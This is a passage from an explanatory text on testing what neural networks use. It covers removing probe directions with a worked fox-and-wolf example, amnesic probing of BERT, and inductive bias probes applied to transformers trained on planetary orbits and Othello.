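A more direct test changes the features and checks whether the network's output changes. The experimenter fits a probe, scales its direction to a vector v of length 1, and removes that direction from every feature vector:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The number h·v measures how far the features extend along v. After the removal, h′·v = h·v − (h·v)(v·v) = 0, so a probe that reads only this direction gives every input the same score. The experimenter then passes h′ through the rest of the network and compares the output with the original.

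If the final layer comes next, the change in the logit of class k is:

z′_k − z_k = −(h·v)(W_k·v)

The logit for class k stays the same if W_k, the row for that class, is at right angles to v. The probabilities also stay the same if every class row has the same component along v, because all the logits then change by the same amount.

In the earlier example, foxes give the features (3, 1), wolves give (1, 3), and the network's row for "dog" is (1, 1). Suppose the row for "cat" is (−1, −1), the row for "bird" is (0, 0), and all biases are zero. The fox probe's direction is (1, −1), or v = (0.707, −0.707) when scaled to length 1.

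| Image | Features | Logits for dog, cat and bird | Probe's probability of "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | (3, 1) | (4, −4, 0) | 98% |
| Fox after removal | (2, 2) | (4, −4, 0) | 50% |
| Wolf | (1, 3) | (4, −4, 0) | 2% |
| Wolf after removal | (2, 2) | (4, −4, 0) | 50% |

The probe can distinguish the animals almost perfectly, but removing its direction changes none of the logits, and the network labels both animals "dog" before and after. If the row for "bird" were (3, −3), the fox would have a "bird" logit of 6, and the network would call it a bird. Removing the direction would lower that logit to 0 and change the answer to "dog", so the network would be using the difference between the animals.

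### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this test to BERT, a model trained to predict words from their context. One removal is often not enough, because information about a property can lie along several directions. The researchers therefore fitted a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, and repeated both steps on what remained until a new classifier did hardly better than always choosing the most common label.

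Removing many directions can harm a network regardless of what information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows results at BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94 per cent.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
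|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe of BERT could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer, but removing that information did not make BERT's word prediction worse. Removing information about the broad part of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing information at random lowered it by about 4. This difference is much stronger evidence that BERT used what the probe had found.

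In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where a phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while random removal lowered it to 57.5 per cent. Removing information about where a phrase ends made slightly more difference. Whether a network uses a piece of information can therefore depend on the task, even if its weights and the probed property stay the same.

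### Damage to other information

The results for grammatical relations are hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 directions from BERT, which has 768 features. Removing random directions did almost as much damage. With the target word hidden, both kinds of removal left an accuracy of 4.7 per cent. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the relations matter for word prediction, but under their own rule, there is no evidence that the model uses a property when random removal does similar or greater damage.

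A second objection is that the probe's directions may also carry information correlated with the property. For example, a direction that distinguishes nouns from verbs might also indicate a word's position in the sentence. Removing random directions does not address this objection, so Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct label for the removed property as extra input and trained its output layer to use that label.

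After the removal, training with extra labels raised accuracy from 61.9 to 97.3 per cent for broad parts of speech, but only from 7.1 to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so the procedure had probably removed other useful information along with the relations. Even full recovery wouldn't rule out such damage, because the extra training could compensate for it. The same training raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when nothing had been removed.

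The projection can also shift the features to values the network doesn't normally receive. If h·v is close to 10 for every input, setting it to zero changes the features a great deal while removing little information. Setting h·v to its average instead would avoid this shift.

### Redundant copies

A network may use a property even if removing the direction a probe finds has no effect on the output. Suppose two features both indicate whether an animal is a fox, and the probe uses only the first while the final layer uses only the second. Removing the first feature leaves the output unchanged, although the output still depends on the same information through the second.

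Repeatedly removing the information a linear probe finds, until no linear probe succeeds, eliminates the copies that a linear classifier can read but can miss copies encoded nonlinearly. The remaining copies matter less if the removal happens just before a linear final layer, because that layer has the same limitation as the probe. If nonlinear layers follow, they can make the information linearly readable again.

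Elazar and colleagues observed such recovery in BERT. In tests where the word was visible, removing the broad part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. Removing it from layers in the second half lowered their accuracy by about 17 to 46 points. So if BERT's output did not change after removal in the first seven layers, that would be weak evidence that BERT did not use the part of speech.

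### Testing how a network extends new data

Removing a direction tests what affects a network's current output. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests what guides a network when it learns something new. Its "inductive bias probe" starts from a proposed description of how the data work, called a world model, which assigns each input a state. For example, if the inputs are sequences of moves along a line with five positions, the state is the position reached. Starting at position 1, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2.

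For a task like this, the test has four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 inputs with these labels.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The experimenters then compare predictions for pairs of inputs. If the network groups inputs by state, two inputs with the same state should get the same prediction each time, and inputs with different states should often get different ones. A network that always gave one answer would meet the first requirement but fail the second. Because the labels are random, a state missing from the 100 examples has no correct answer, and the test measures only which inputs the network treats as alike.

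In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planet positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in held-out positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. They compared the copies' predictions with those of simple models that received the state directly. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

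They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they searched for an equation that fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different equation, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the planet's mass, through the cosine of a cosine. They applied the same search to the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour model that received the true state, and it recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The search could therefore find the law when the predictions followed it.

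### Legal moves and whole boards

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello, a board game whose state is the position of all the pieces. The table compares a pretrained transformer with one that started from random weights. On both inductive-bias scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The last column gives accuracy after fine-tuning the network to predict which player has more pieces.

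| Transformer | Same prediction for the same board | Different predictions for different boards | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Pretrained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

Pretraining did not improve the network's score on the inductive bias probe, but it greatly improved how well the network learned the new task. Across all the architectures, networks with higher scores tended to do better on new tasks, but this result shows that the scores can fail to reflect a large benefit of pretraining.

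One explanation is that the network partly groups boards by their legal moves. Its predictions differed less between boards with the same legal moves than between boards with different legal moves (0.458 against 0.625). A network needs only the legal moves to make legal predictions, and the pretrained transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9 per cent of the time.

A network could also score below 1 on distinguishing boards even if it represented every square perfectly, because it would give two boards that differ by one piece very similar features and often the same label. The planetary test is less open to this objection because its benchmark is a model that extends the same data from the true state.

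### What the test adds to a held-out class

A linear probe can pick out a held-out class even if the network organises its other inputs by a different property. The inductive bias probe tests which distinctions the whole network carries over to many new tasks. Vafa and colleagues point out that several descriptions of the state may be decodable from a network's features, and that an ordinary probe cannot identify which one the network relies on.

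The fine-tuning test doesn't settle what the original network used for its predictions either. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a network could base its planetary predictions on one description and use another when it learns to predict forces. Finding out what affected the original predictions would require a causal test on the unchanged network.

Vafa and colleagues present the test as a way to find out whether a network has moved from accurate prediction to deeper understanding, as physics did from Kepler to Newton. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) agree that the transformer failed to learn Newtonian mechanics, but they attribute the failure to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring positions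 were no more alike than those for distant ones.

When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained vectors, it explained about 86 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. If the bins are spread evenly over 100 astronomical units, the typical error is about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. They argue that a network with such a poor map of space cannot work out gravitational forces. But the transformer's predictions had far smaller errors, so it must have had access to more accurate positions in a form the linear probe missed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be nonlinear.

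They also report that three changes to the design led transformers to represent Newtonian forces: continuous coordinates, noise in the training sequences, and access only to the most recent positions. With a longer history, the networks fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. This suggests that learning by prediction did not make the original failure inevitable. However, finding forces in a network's features does not test whether the network uses them to extend new data.

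The ellipses also show that a network can score low on the inductive bias probe without lacking understanding. A network that had learned Kepler's geometry would have an accurate and general description of orbits but could still fail a test based on forces. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenter has to choose the description in advance, so a low score is evidence that the network has not learned that description, but it does not identify the one the network has learned.
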